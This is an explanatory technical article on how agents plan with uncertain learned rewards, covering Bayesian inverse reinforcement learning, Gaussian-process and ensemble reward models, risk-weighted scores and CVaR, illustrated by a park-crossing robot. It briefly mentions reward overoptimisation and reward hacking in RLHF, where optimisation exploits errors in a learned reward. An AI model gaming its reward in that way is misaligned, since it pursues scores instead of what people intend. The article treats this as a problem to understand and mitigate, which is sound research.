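# Risk-averse and risk-seeking planning with an uncertain learned reward

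## What happens when an agent plans with a reward it has learned?

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making decisions in sequence, where each action changes the situation that the agent faces next. The agent, which may be a robot or a program, observes the state of its surroundings and acts. A reward function assigns each state or action a number that measures how good it is. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) formulates the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of those numbers. The reward is easy to write down for chess, but nobody has managed to write one for driving in traffic or giving helpful advice that captures everything people care about. Researchers therefore fit a function, called the learned reward or reward model, to evidence about what people want.

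A learned reward tends to be accurate where there was plenty of evidence and close to guesswork elsewhere. Some methods also estimate how uncertain each predicted reward is. An agent can ignore this uncertainty, avoid states where it is high, or seek them out.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a park. A gravel path runs around the edge, and every demonstration people gave the robot used it. A shorter route crosses a bed of moss, which appears in none of the demonstrations.

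### States, policies and value iteration

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$, a reward function $R(s)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the robot, a state is a position in the park and an action is a move in some direction. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a route, $R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots$, and the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of a robot that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

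Value iteration finds the best policy when the reward and the transitions are known. It starts from any guess $V_0$ and applies one update to every state, over and over:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_n(s')$$

The new value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states it might lead to. The values converge, and the optimal policy takes the maximising action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* credits the method to Bellman's work of 1957 and gives a stopping rule. If no value changed by more than $\epsilon$ in the last sweep, the policy based on the current values falls short of the optimum by at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.18.

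The update needs a single number $R(s)$ for every state. Learning from people does not supply one.

### Where a learned reward comes from

An agent can learn a reward from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert was pursuing from what the expert did. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that the expert picks action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a,R))$. Here $Q^*$ is the expected return, under reward function $R$, from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Multiplying these probabilities by a prior over reward functions and normalising gives the posterior, which is the distribution over possible rewards given the demonstrations.

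They needed a whole distribution over rewards because demonstrations seldom single out one. In their small example, the expert's action in state 1 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three states would explain the behaviour. More generally, *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) points out that infinitely many rewards typically make the observed behaviour optimal.

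A reward can also be learned from comparisons. A person judges which of two states, routes or texts is better, and the model gives item 2 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)})$ of being preferred, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two items. The outcome is nearly certain when the rewards are far apart and close to 50/50 when they are similar. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking*, obtained comparisons without asking anyone to judge. They assumed that a later image in a demonstrated ultrasound scan is usually better than an earlier one, because the person holding the probe is searching for something and generally gets closer to it. People can also rate single items on a scale, and a function is then trained to predict the scores.

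Finally, someone may write a reward down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a written reward as evidence of the intended reward, not as its definition. It assumes that a designer tends to choose a written reward (a proxy) that leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. Two rewards that would have produced the same behaviour there are then equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote. If the park robot's designer tested it only on gravel and grass, the written reward gives no information about moss, even if it assigns moss a number. The paper's best-known example uses lava instead of moss.

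Each of these posteriors assumes a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results on what happens when that model is wrong. Hong and others, for example, found that in problems with continuous actions, even tiny errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, which means that a narrow posterior can still be wrong.

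### Two kinds of uncertainty

The robot's uncertainty about the moss is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. A few demonstrations in which people cross the moss, or carefully walk round it, would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome. For example, a wheel might slip on loose gravel once in every ten crossings and delay the robot by a minute. More data would give a more precise estimate of the slip rate, but the robot still couldn't predict whether the wheel would slip on the next crossing.

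*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in an MDP. Epistemic uncertainty is about which transition function or reward function is the true one, and aleatoric uncertainty remains even when both are known. The sum over $s'$ in value iteration averages over aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether the wheels slip, but doesn't account for epistemic uncertainty, such as that about the moss. Rigter uses "risk-averse" for either kind, but the relevant sense for an agent with a learned reward is narrower. When two options have the same mean, a risk-averse agent prefers the one with less epistemic uncertainty about the reward, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the one with more.

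### Why planning on expected reward ignores uncertainty

The natural way to plan with a distribution over rewards is to maximise the expected return under it, which uses only the distribution's mean.

Suppose crossing the park by gravel is worth 1. With probability 0.9, nobody minds a robot on the moss, and the shortcut is worth 2 because it saves time. With probability 0.1, the moss is a protected bed and crossing it is worth −6. The mean is $0.9\times 2 - 0.1\times 6 = 1.2$, so a robot that maximises expected return drives over the moss. A second robot whose posterior is certain that the moss is worth exactly 1.2 makes the same choice, although only the first robot is taking a one-in-ten chance of doing real damage.

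Ramachandran and Amir proved the general fact. Write the rewards of all states as a vector $R$ and the transition probabilities under a policy as a matrix $T^\pi$. The value of the policy satisfies $V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi$, and solving for it gives

$$V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$$

Let $w(s,\pi)$ be the row of the inverse matrix that belongs to the starting state $s$. It holds the expected discounted number of visits to each state, known as the occupancy measure, and it depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward. The value of the policy is therefore a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights, and an expectation passes straight through such a sum:

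$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s)] = \mathbb{E}[w(s,\pi)\cdot R] = w(s,\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R]$$

Only the mean reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ appears on the right-hand side, so two posteriors with the same mean rank all policies identically, however different their spread. Schwarzer and colleagues extend the result beyond finite state spaces, provided that rewards are bounded and that the agent either discounts the future or stops collecting reward after a fixed number of steps. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward also minimises Bayesian regret, which is the expected shortfall against the policy that would be best if the true reward were known.

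An agent that maximises expected return under a distribution over reward functions can plan with the mean reward function alone. Ramachandran and Amir saw this as an advantage because it replaces a difficult optimisation over the whole distribution with ordinary planning on one reward function, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw it as a drawback because it discards the uncertainty captured by the inference. Many systems discard that uncertainty before planning begins. Schwarzer and colleagues show that a model trained to predict rewards with squared error converges, given enough data and capacity, to the posterior mean, so an ordinary reward model that outputs one number gives the planner no information about the spread.

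The theorem covers only the mean. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the most probable reward as the other usual choice, but that would be worse in the park. The most probable value of the moss is 2, so a planner that used it would ignore the −6.

Planning on the mean seems reasonable if the reward measures everything that matters and the posterior is right. If a damaged moss bed deserves more weight than −6, its reward should be lower, and adding caution on top would count the same harm twice. An argument for departing from the mean therefore has to dispute one of these premises. The easiest to dispute is that the posterior is right, because in unfamiliar states the mean often reflects the prior more than any evidence. For example, the model of Burke and colleagues gives roughly neutral rewards to states that no demonstration visited,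 because of how the model is built rather than anything learned about those states. A planner that searches through many options will also tend to find the ones whose predicted reward is too high. This problem becomes acute in reward overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The proof also holds the weights $w(s,\pi)$ fixed while the reward varies, which is valid only if the agent learns nothing more about the reward while acting. Suppose the gravel is worth 1.5 instead of 1, the robot has ten crossings to make (without discounting), and someone tells it the true value of the moss after its first trip there. If the moss is worth exactly 1.2, the robot should stay on the gravel and collect 15. Under the uncertain posterior, which has the same mean, it should try the moss first. With probability 0.9 it discovers that the moss is worth 2 and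 collects 20 in all. Otherwise it loses 6, returns to the gravel and ends with 7.5. The average is 18.75, so the best policy here depends on more than the mean reward. Rigter treats such problems as Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which the state includes the agent's current belief, so that a plan can account for what the agent will find out.

### From the mean to an acquisition function

Solving a Bayes-adaptive problem exactly is usually infeasible, and it would not help an agent whose posterior is wrong. A cruder approach comes from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements. The method fits a probabilistic model, commonly a Gaussian process, to the measurements made so far. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ at every point. The method then computes a score from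 $\mu$ and $\sigma$, called the acquisition function, measures the unknown function where the score is highest, and refits the model. A common choice of score is the upper confidence bound, $\mu$ plus a multiple of $\sigma$, which is larger where the estimate is high or uncertain. Burke and colleagues used this kind of score to choose where their robot should place its ultrasound probe.

Planning with a learned reward can borrow the score without the loop of measurements. Put $\mu(s) + k\sigma(s)$ where $R(s)$ stood in value iteration, as Burke and colleagues suggested in outline, and the rest of the algorithm stays as it was:

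$$V_{n+1}(s) = \mu(s) + k\,\sigma(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_n(s')$$

The number $k$ is the risk weight. A negative $k$ lowers the reward wherever the posterior is wide, which makes the agent risk-averse. When $k$ is zero, the agent plans with the mean reward and is risk-neutral. A positive $k$ adds a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the agent risk-seeking.

In the park, the moss has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. We assume the gravel has a standard deviation of 0.2 and treat each crossing as a single choice.

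| Risk weight $k$ | Score of moss | Score of gravel, if its mean is 1 | Score of gravel, if its mean is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| +1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

When the gravel is worth 1, the risk-neutral robot crosses the moss, but a robot with $k$ below about −0.09 stays on the path. When the gravel is worth 1.5, the risk-neutral robot stays on the path, but one with $k$ above about 0.14 crosses the moss. The two options have similar means but very different uncertainties, so a small weight on uncertainty can reverse the decision in either direction.

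In Bayesian optimisation, the bonus that a positive $k$ gives to uncertain options helps because a measurement follows every choice and makes the next one better informed. But a robot that crosses the moss and never finds out whether anyone minded has taken the risk without learning anything that could improve its next choice.

Notation varies between papers. Some authors write the cautious score as $\mu - k\sigma$ with a positive $k$, which is equivalent to a negative $k$ in $\mu + k\sigma$. The letter β has several meanings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it for how close to optimal they assume the reward's designer to be, which is nearly the role that α plays for Ramachandran and Amir. *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression* (2013) uses it for the discount factor. Work on Bayesian optimisation often uses β in the weight on the uncertainty, written $k$ above. Papers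 on training language models commonly use it for the KL coefficient, the weight of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. A "large β" may therefore mean a risk-seeking agent in one paper and a language model that barely moves from its starting point in another. Writing τ for the KL coefficient distinguishes it from the risk weight.

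## How does a probabilistic reward model measure its own uncertainty?

To compute the score $\mu + k\sigma$, a planner needs a mean and a standard deviation for every state it might consider, including states that nobody has demonstrated, compared or rated. Gaussian process regression gives both in two short formulas. It works best with little data and few features, such as when a robot chooses between routes, and its assumptions are explicit enough to show what $\sigma$ does and doesn't measure. Reward models for language are too large for it, so their builders use methods that need less computation, some of which reuse parts of its calculation.

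### From a prior to a mean and a standard deviation

A Gaussian process (GP) treats the unknown reward of every state as a random variable. Rasmussen and Williams, in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on GPs, define it by requiring only that any finite selection of these variables has a joint Gaussian distribution. For example, the unknown rewards of any five places in the park follow a five-dimensional Gaussian, both before and after anyone has rated a place.

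Two functions specify the prior. The mean function gives the expected reward of each state before any data, and it is usually zero. The kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states, so it determines how much a rating of one state reveals about another. Most papers write the kernel as $k$, but the letter $c$ keeps it apart from the risk weight. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

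$$c(s,s') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|s-s'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the length scale, roughly the distance one must move before the reward can change much. Under this prior, two states much closer together than $\ell$ have almost the same reward, and two states several length scales apart have practically independent rewards.

Suppose people have rated $n$ states, and each rating $y_i$ is the true reward plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. One could imagine drawing reward functions at random from the prior and throwing away those that disagree with the ratings. With Gaussian distributions there is an exact shortcut:

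$$\mu(s) = c_*^\top (C + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(s) = c(s,s) - c_*^\top (C + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} c_*$$

The matrix $C$ holds the covariances between all pairs of rated states, and the vector $c_*$ holds those between the new state $s$ and each rated state. The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The variance is the prior variance minus a second term, which is how much the ratings reduce uncertainty about the reward at $s$.

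In a simple example, the prior mean is 0, the prior variance and length scale are both 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only data point is a state with a rating of 1. The matrix $C+\sigma_n^2 I$ is then the number 1.01. At distance $d$ from the rated state, the formulas reduce to $\mu = e^{-d^2/2}/1.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 - e^{-d^2}/1.01$.

| Distance from the rated state | Covariance with it | μ | σ |
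|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At distance 0, the mean is slightly below 1 because the rating is noisy and the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. At distance 1, the mean is still 60% of the rating, but σ is already 80% of its prior value because the rating reduces the variance in proportion to the square of the covariance. At distance 3, the rating has almost no influence, so the mean and σ are close to their prior values.

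An unseen state therefore looks neutral, as it did in Burke and colleagues' model. Only its σ of 1.00 distinguishes it from a state that people have rated neutral a hundred times.

As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the formula for σ depends on which states people rated, not on the ratings they gave. If two people both rate a state 1, σ there falls to 0.07. If one rates it 1 and the other rates it −1, σ still falls to 0.07, and the mean is 0. Their disagreement raises σ only if someone re-estimates the noise level in response to it.

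This σ also excludes the rating noise. Predicting the next rating of the state at distance 0 requires adding the noise variance, which raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.14. The noise is aleatoric, so an agent averse to epistemic uncertainty should leave it out.

Exact GP regression on $n$ training cases requires factorising an $n \times n$ covariance matrix. This takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training cases when they modelled the joint torques of a robot arm, so they used an approximation built on a subset of 4,096.

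### Learning from comparisons

People find it hard to put a number on a robot's behaviour and much easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, kept the GP prior and changed the model of the data. They assumed that independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$ distorts the reward of each item, and that the person then picks whichever item seems better. The difference between two such errors has variance $2\sigma_n^2$, so the probability of preferring item 2 is

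$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_2-r_1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probit model. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)})$ has nearly the same shape but heavier tails, which makes it more forgiving of an occasional perverse answer. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a toolbox for tuning walking robots and assistive devices to people's preferences, support both curves and report better results with the sigmoid for that reason.

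With either curve, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, because it multiplies a Gaussian prior by one S-shaped curve for every comparison. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation. It finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the log posterior curves there, and substitutes a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature. Chu and Ghahramani show that finding the peak is a convex problem, so a standard optimiser won't get stuck on a lesser one. If $\hat r$ is the vector of rewards at the peak and $\Lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood, the prediction for a new state is

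$$\mu(s) = c_*^\top C^{-1}\hat r, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = c(s,s) - c_*^\top (C+\Lambda^{-1})^{-1}c_*$$

The variance formula is the same as for ratings, with $\Lambda^{-1}$ in place of the noise matrix. Computation time is cubic in the number of distinct items rather than the number of comparisons, which may be far larger.

Other approximations include variational methods, which search a family of convenient distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. Another is expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to each comparison's contribution in turn and repeats until the fits stop changing. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) describe expectation propagation as more accurate than the Laplace approximation, but chose Laplace because it is faster.

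A comparison provides much less information than a rating. Suppose two items have independent rewards, each with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and a person prefers item 2 under the sigmoid model. The posterior peaks at 0.34 for item 2 and −0.34 for item 1. The Laplace approximation lowers σ for each from 1.00 to only 0.92, whereas the rating in the earlier example lowered it to 0.10. Even unlimited comparisons between these two items would leave σ at 0.71, because adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the differences that comparisons measure.

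For the same reason, the difference between two rewards can be much less uncertain than either reward. Two states that are 0.1 length scales apart and far from all data each have a σ of 1.00, but their rewards have a correlation of 0.995, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.10. The GP provides this covariance, but a score that uses only the σ of each state omits it.

Bıyık and colleagues used the posterior to choose questions as well as to learn from the answers. Each comparison yields at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. Their method scores a question by how unpredictable the answer is under the current posterior, minus how unpredictable it would still be if the reward function were known. The score is high when the model is unsure which behaviour a person would prefer but the person would find the choice easy. A question that compares a behaviour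 with itself scores zero, because its answer would be just as unpredictable if the reward function were known.

They tested the method in two simulated tasks. In Driver, another car cuts in front of the robot's car, and the reward depends on the distance to that car, speed, heading and position in the lane. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets, and the reward depends on how far the capsule travels and how often it flips. Simulated people with random linear or quadratic rewards gave noisy answers to up to 200 questions, in five runs for each setting. The GP predicted preferences better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic, even though the linear model's questions were also chosen to be informative. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the GP caught up. In both tasks, choosing informative questions worked better than choosing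 questions at random.

Ten people taught a Fetch robot a kind of mini-golf. Each privately gave eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the targets' locations and learned the reward as a function of shot speed and angle. Every participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods and five random questions as a test.

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
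|---|---|---|
| GP, informative questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, informative questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The differences between the first method and each of the others were statistically significant at the 5% level. The linear model failed because a linear reward always has its maximum at an extreme of speed or angle, so it can't favour a target in the middle. The two GP methods used the same model and the same number of answers, so the gap between them comes from using the posterior's uncertainty to pick the questions. This gap is decent evidence that the uncertainty is informative, though each accuracy figure comes from only 50 answers. It isn't evidence that σ has the right size, which a planner weighing σ against reward would need, because σ can rank questions usefully without having the right size.

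Later work has kept most of this design. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) still takes Chu and Ghahramani as a starting point, and Burke and colleagues fitted a GP reward to comparisons between moments of a demonstration.

### Learning from demonstrations

A GP can also represent the reward in inverse reinforcement learning, but the likelihood is harder to compute because it is the probability of the expert's actions under a given reward. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, made this manageable by learning the reward directly at only a small set of inducing points, which are combinations of feature values, typically those of the states the expert visited. An optimiser adjusts the rewards at these points and the kernel's parameters until the expert's behaviour becomes probable.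 The GP then predicts the reward of every other state.

The kernel has a separate weight for each feature, so the method also estimates which features matter to the expert. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) applies the same GP reward to continuous control. It finds that a linear reward needs fewer examples if the right features are available, but the GP can work with much less expressive features.

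In the poster by Levine and colleagues, the full reward is the posterior mean of the GP, and the likelihood of the demonstrations is evaluated at that mean too. The planner receives one number per state, so a method can use a GP without producing the σ that cautious or bold planning needs. Even a σ computed afterwards from the inducing points would treat their fitted rewards as exact.

### Cheaper uncertainty for larger models

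Reward models for language models score text with a network that has billions of weights. Nobody can choose a sensible length scale over raw text, and there are too many comparisons for exact GP regression. The alternatives differ in which part of the model they treat as uncertain.

The simplest model in this family gives each state or text a vector of features $\phi$ and sets the reward to $w\cdot\phi$, where only the weights $w$ are uncertain. If the ratings have Gaussian noise, the posterior over $w$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $S$, and the reward has variance $\phi^\top S\,\phi$. With comparisons or demonstrations, one can sample $w$ from the posterior and measure how much $w\cdot\phi$ varies across the samples. The same samples work for every state, so each new reward takes one dot product per sample. Bıyık and colleagues note that a GP requires new sampling for each behaviour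 considered.

GP regression with a squared-exponential kernel is a linear model with infinitely many features, and its σ levels off at a prior value away from the data. In a linear model with a short feature list, σ instead grows with the size of the features. A state whose features are all zero therefore has a σ of zero, even if the data contain nothing like it.

A Bayesian last layer applies the linear model to a neural network. The network's final layer multiplies a feature vector by weights to produce the reward, so one can freeze everything below it and put a posterior on those weights alone. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this after ordinary training, for a final layer of about 512 parameters. The Laplace approximation centres the posterior on the trained weights and gives it covariance $H^{-1}$. For sigmoid comparisons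 with a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ on the weights,

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i u_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two texts in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the answer the person gave. An evenly matched comparison has weight 0.25. One that the model already predicts with 99% confidence has weight 0.0099, about 25 times less, and hardly reduces σ.

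Measuring this uncertainty takes little compute, only one pass through the network plus a matrix–vector product that grows with the square of the number of features, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a language model against a learned reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works out what the reward model's posterior implies for advantages, which measure how much better a response scores than others to the same prompt. Using only the posterior mean gives the ordinary update, as with planning on expected reward. Including the spread also gives the probability that an advantage has the wrong sign, which is 16% for an advantage of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

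Freezing the lower layers leaves out uncertainty about the features they compute. Some methods capture some of this uncertainty by applying the Laplace approximation to a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that fine-tuning adds throughout a network. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a variational model that infers a posterior over rewards from a few examples supplied with the text.

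Ensembles are the most common choice for language models, according to the survey of methods in *RewardUQ* (2026). An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in, for example, their random starting weights or the order of their training data. The variance of their scores serves as the measure of uncertainty, without a formula for the posterior. Researchers hope the models agree where the data constrain them and disagree where they don't. An ensemble of five full networks requires five training runs and five passes per text, though members can share a frozen network and differ only in their final layers.

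A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the spread in its members' scores. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members with Gaussian scores. The error is 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. If a planner multiplies the estimated standard deviation σ by a risk weight, the error affects its decisions. The formula also assumes that the members are independent draws, so it doesn't account for mistakes they all make, which add nothing to their variance.

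These methods usually summarise the reward by μ and σ, which can hide an important tail. The moss in the park had a one-in-ten chance of being worth −6, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts the chance of a reward below −5 at only 0.5%. Quantile models avoid this problem by predicting several points of the distribution. To learn the 10% quantile from ratings, training penalises each unit of overprediction nine times as heavily as each unit of underprediction, so the best prediction is the value that one rating in ten falls below. Hahami and colleagues describe work by Dorka, who uses this method to learn a whole reward distribution, possibly with several peaks, and trains the language model on its lower quantiles. The method needs a single network with more outputs.

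But those quantiles describe how ratings vary for texts like the ones in the data. If people disagree about a joke, the predicted spread stays wide however many of them rate it. Nothing in training forces the spread to widen for an unfamiliar text. *RewardUQ* likewise classes the variance as aleatoric in models that predict a mean and a variance. It also lists methods that use the margin between two rewards as a measure of uncertainty, but the margin measures how predictable a person's choice between the two texts is. A margin of zero makes the choice unpredictable even when the model has ample data showing that the texts are equally good. An agent that uses either the predicted spread or the margin as its σ will avoid controversial texts and may choose unfamiliar ones without caution.

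### What σ leaves out

In the earlier example with a single rating of 1, increasing the length scale from 1 to 3 changes the predictions for a state at distance 3 without any new data. Its σ falls from 1.00 to about 0.80 and its mean rises from 0.01 to 0.60. Its score therefore rises from −0.99 to −0.20 with a risk weight of −1, and from 1.01 to 1.40 with a weight of +1.

The usual way to choose a length scale is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all functions the prior allows. Chu and Ghahramani do this for comparisons. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate it with data drawn from a GP whose true length scale is 1 and whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. They fix the length scale at 0.3 and then at 3, re-estimating the other parameters each time. With the short scale, the fitted function changes quickly and has almost no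 noise, and σ rises sharply between the data points. With the long scale, the fitted function changes slowly and the noise level is 0.89. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher at the true settings.

It can do so because the data cover the region of interest. With the single rating, the marginal likelihood is the same for both length scales, since under either one the rating has mean 0 and variance 1.01. If all the park robot's data come from the gravel, they show how quickly the reward varies along the gravel, but applying that length scale to the moss is a guess. The reported σ is computed as if the guess were right. Averaging over many length scales would better reflect this uncertainty, but Chu and Ghahramani think the computation could be prohibitive.

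A missing feature does more damage. Suppose the kernel compares places only by their position, and the moss begins 0.1 length scales from a stretch of gravel that someone rated 1. Just inside the moss, the GP gives a mean of 0.99 and a σ of 0.14. If the true reward there is −6, it lies about 50 standard deviations below the mean, so no reasonable amount of risk aversion would keep the robot off the moss. Adding surface type as a feature, with moss and gravel 3 length scales apart, brings σ back to 1.00. A method that estimates each feature's relevance can't fix the problem if the data contain only gravel, because the surface type never varies. A neural network has the same weakness if its frozen layers give nearly identical features to two texts whose differences matter to people.

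σ is calculated with the model of the human held fixed. Tucker and colleagues assume more noise in users' suggestions than in their comparisons, and still more in labels on a scale. They set these noise levels, which determine how fast σ shrinks, by judgement about people rather than from the posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) relaxes the assumption that all raters are alike. It multiplies the reward difference inside the sigmoid by a factor that depends on the rater's background, and learns that factor along with the reward. A factor near zero means the rater answers almost at random, and a negative one means the rater tends to choose the worse text.

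Ignoring such differences can cause a large error. Suppose half the raters toss a coin, and the other half follow the sigmoid with a true reward difference of 0.85 and so choose the better text 70% of the time. Overall, the better text wins 60% of comparisons. A model that assumes identical raters infers a difference of 0.41, with a standard error of only 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons. More answers from the same raters would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

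Hahami and colleagues say that σ should be used only if it is calibrated, meaning that it tracks the actual uncertainty about the reward. They point out that ordinary comparison data leave out the rater's confidence, since a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same label. Recording that confidence and training on it should improve calibration. One can then check calibration on comparisons held back from training, for instance by testing whether the model is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. However, held-back comparisons usually come from the same places as the training data, so the robot could pass the test on gravel even if its σ for moss is badly wrong.

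## Which formulas turn uncertainty into caution or boldness?

A reward posterior gives a range of possible values for each option, but a planner needs one number per option to choose between them. The formulas that produce this number differ in which part of the posterior they use and what they assume about its shape.

Suppose a robot can cross a park by three routes. It will cross once and learn nothing from the crossing. Its posterior for each route's reward is Gaussian:

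- Route A has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1, because people have often demonstrated it.
- Route B has μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.6, because it resembles routes people have used.
- Route C has μ = 0.7 and σ = 1.5, because nobody has tried anything like it.

### Adding a multiple of σ

B has the highest score $\mu + k\sigma$ when $k = 0$. The scores of A and B are equal when $1.0 + 0.1k = 1.2 + 0.6k$, which gives $k = -0.4$, and the robot takes A below that value. The scores of B and C are equal at $k \approx 0.56$, and the robot takes C above that value.

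For a Gaussian posterior, each value of $k$ corresponds to a percentile. With $k = -1.645$, the score is the 5th percentile, so the true reward has a 95% chance of being higher. In general, setting $k = \Phi^{-1}(p)$ makes the score the quantile at probability $p$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The robot takes route A if it scores routes by a percentile below the 34th, B if the percentile is between the 34th and 71st, and C if it is above the 71st.

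The percentile reading fails for other shapes of posterior, and the score itself can rank options badly, because a standard deviation counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose a route is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. It can't turn out worse than a route that is certainly worth 1. But its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 3, so with $k = -1$ it scores −1, and the robot rejects it for the certain route, which scores 1. This can't happen between two Gaussian options with different σ, since the wider one always has some chance of being worse.

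### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. It is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define it for rewards as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_p\,dp$$

where $q_p$ is the quantile at probability $p$, also known as the value at risk. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

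A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, whereas CVaR does. The moss from the earlier example is worth 2 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1. Its 15th percentile is 2, and its CVaR at 15% is −3.33. If the −6 were −60, the 15th percentile would still be 2, but the CVaR would be about −39.

For a Gaussian, CVaR is again the mean plus a multiple of σ. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the formula for losses, where the bad tail is the upper one. The equivalent for rewards is $\mu - \sigma f(z_\alpha)/\alpha$, where $f$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile. At $\alpha = 0.05$, $f(z_\alpha)$ is 0.103, so CVaR is $\mu - 2.06\sigma$.

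The multiplier in their formulas also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. With the same μ and σ, the multiplier at 5% is 2.19 for a logistic distribution and 2.34 for a Laplace distribution, both modestly higher than for a normal distribution because their tails are heavier. For the moss, though, the worst 5% of cases are all worth −6, which is three standard deviations below the mean.

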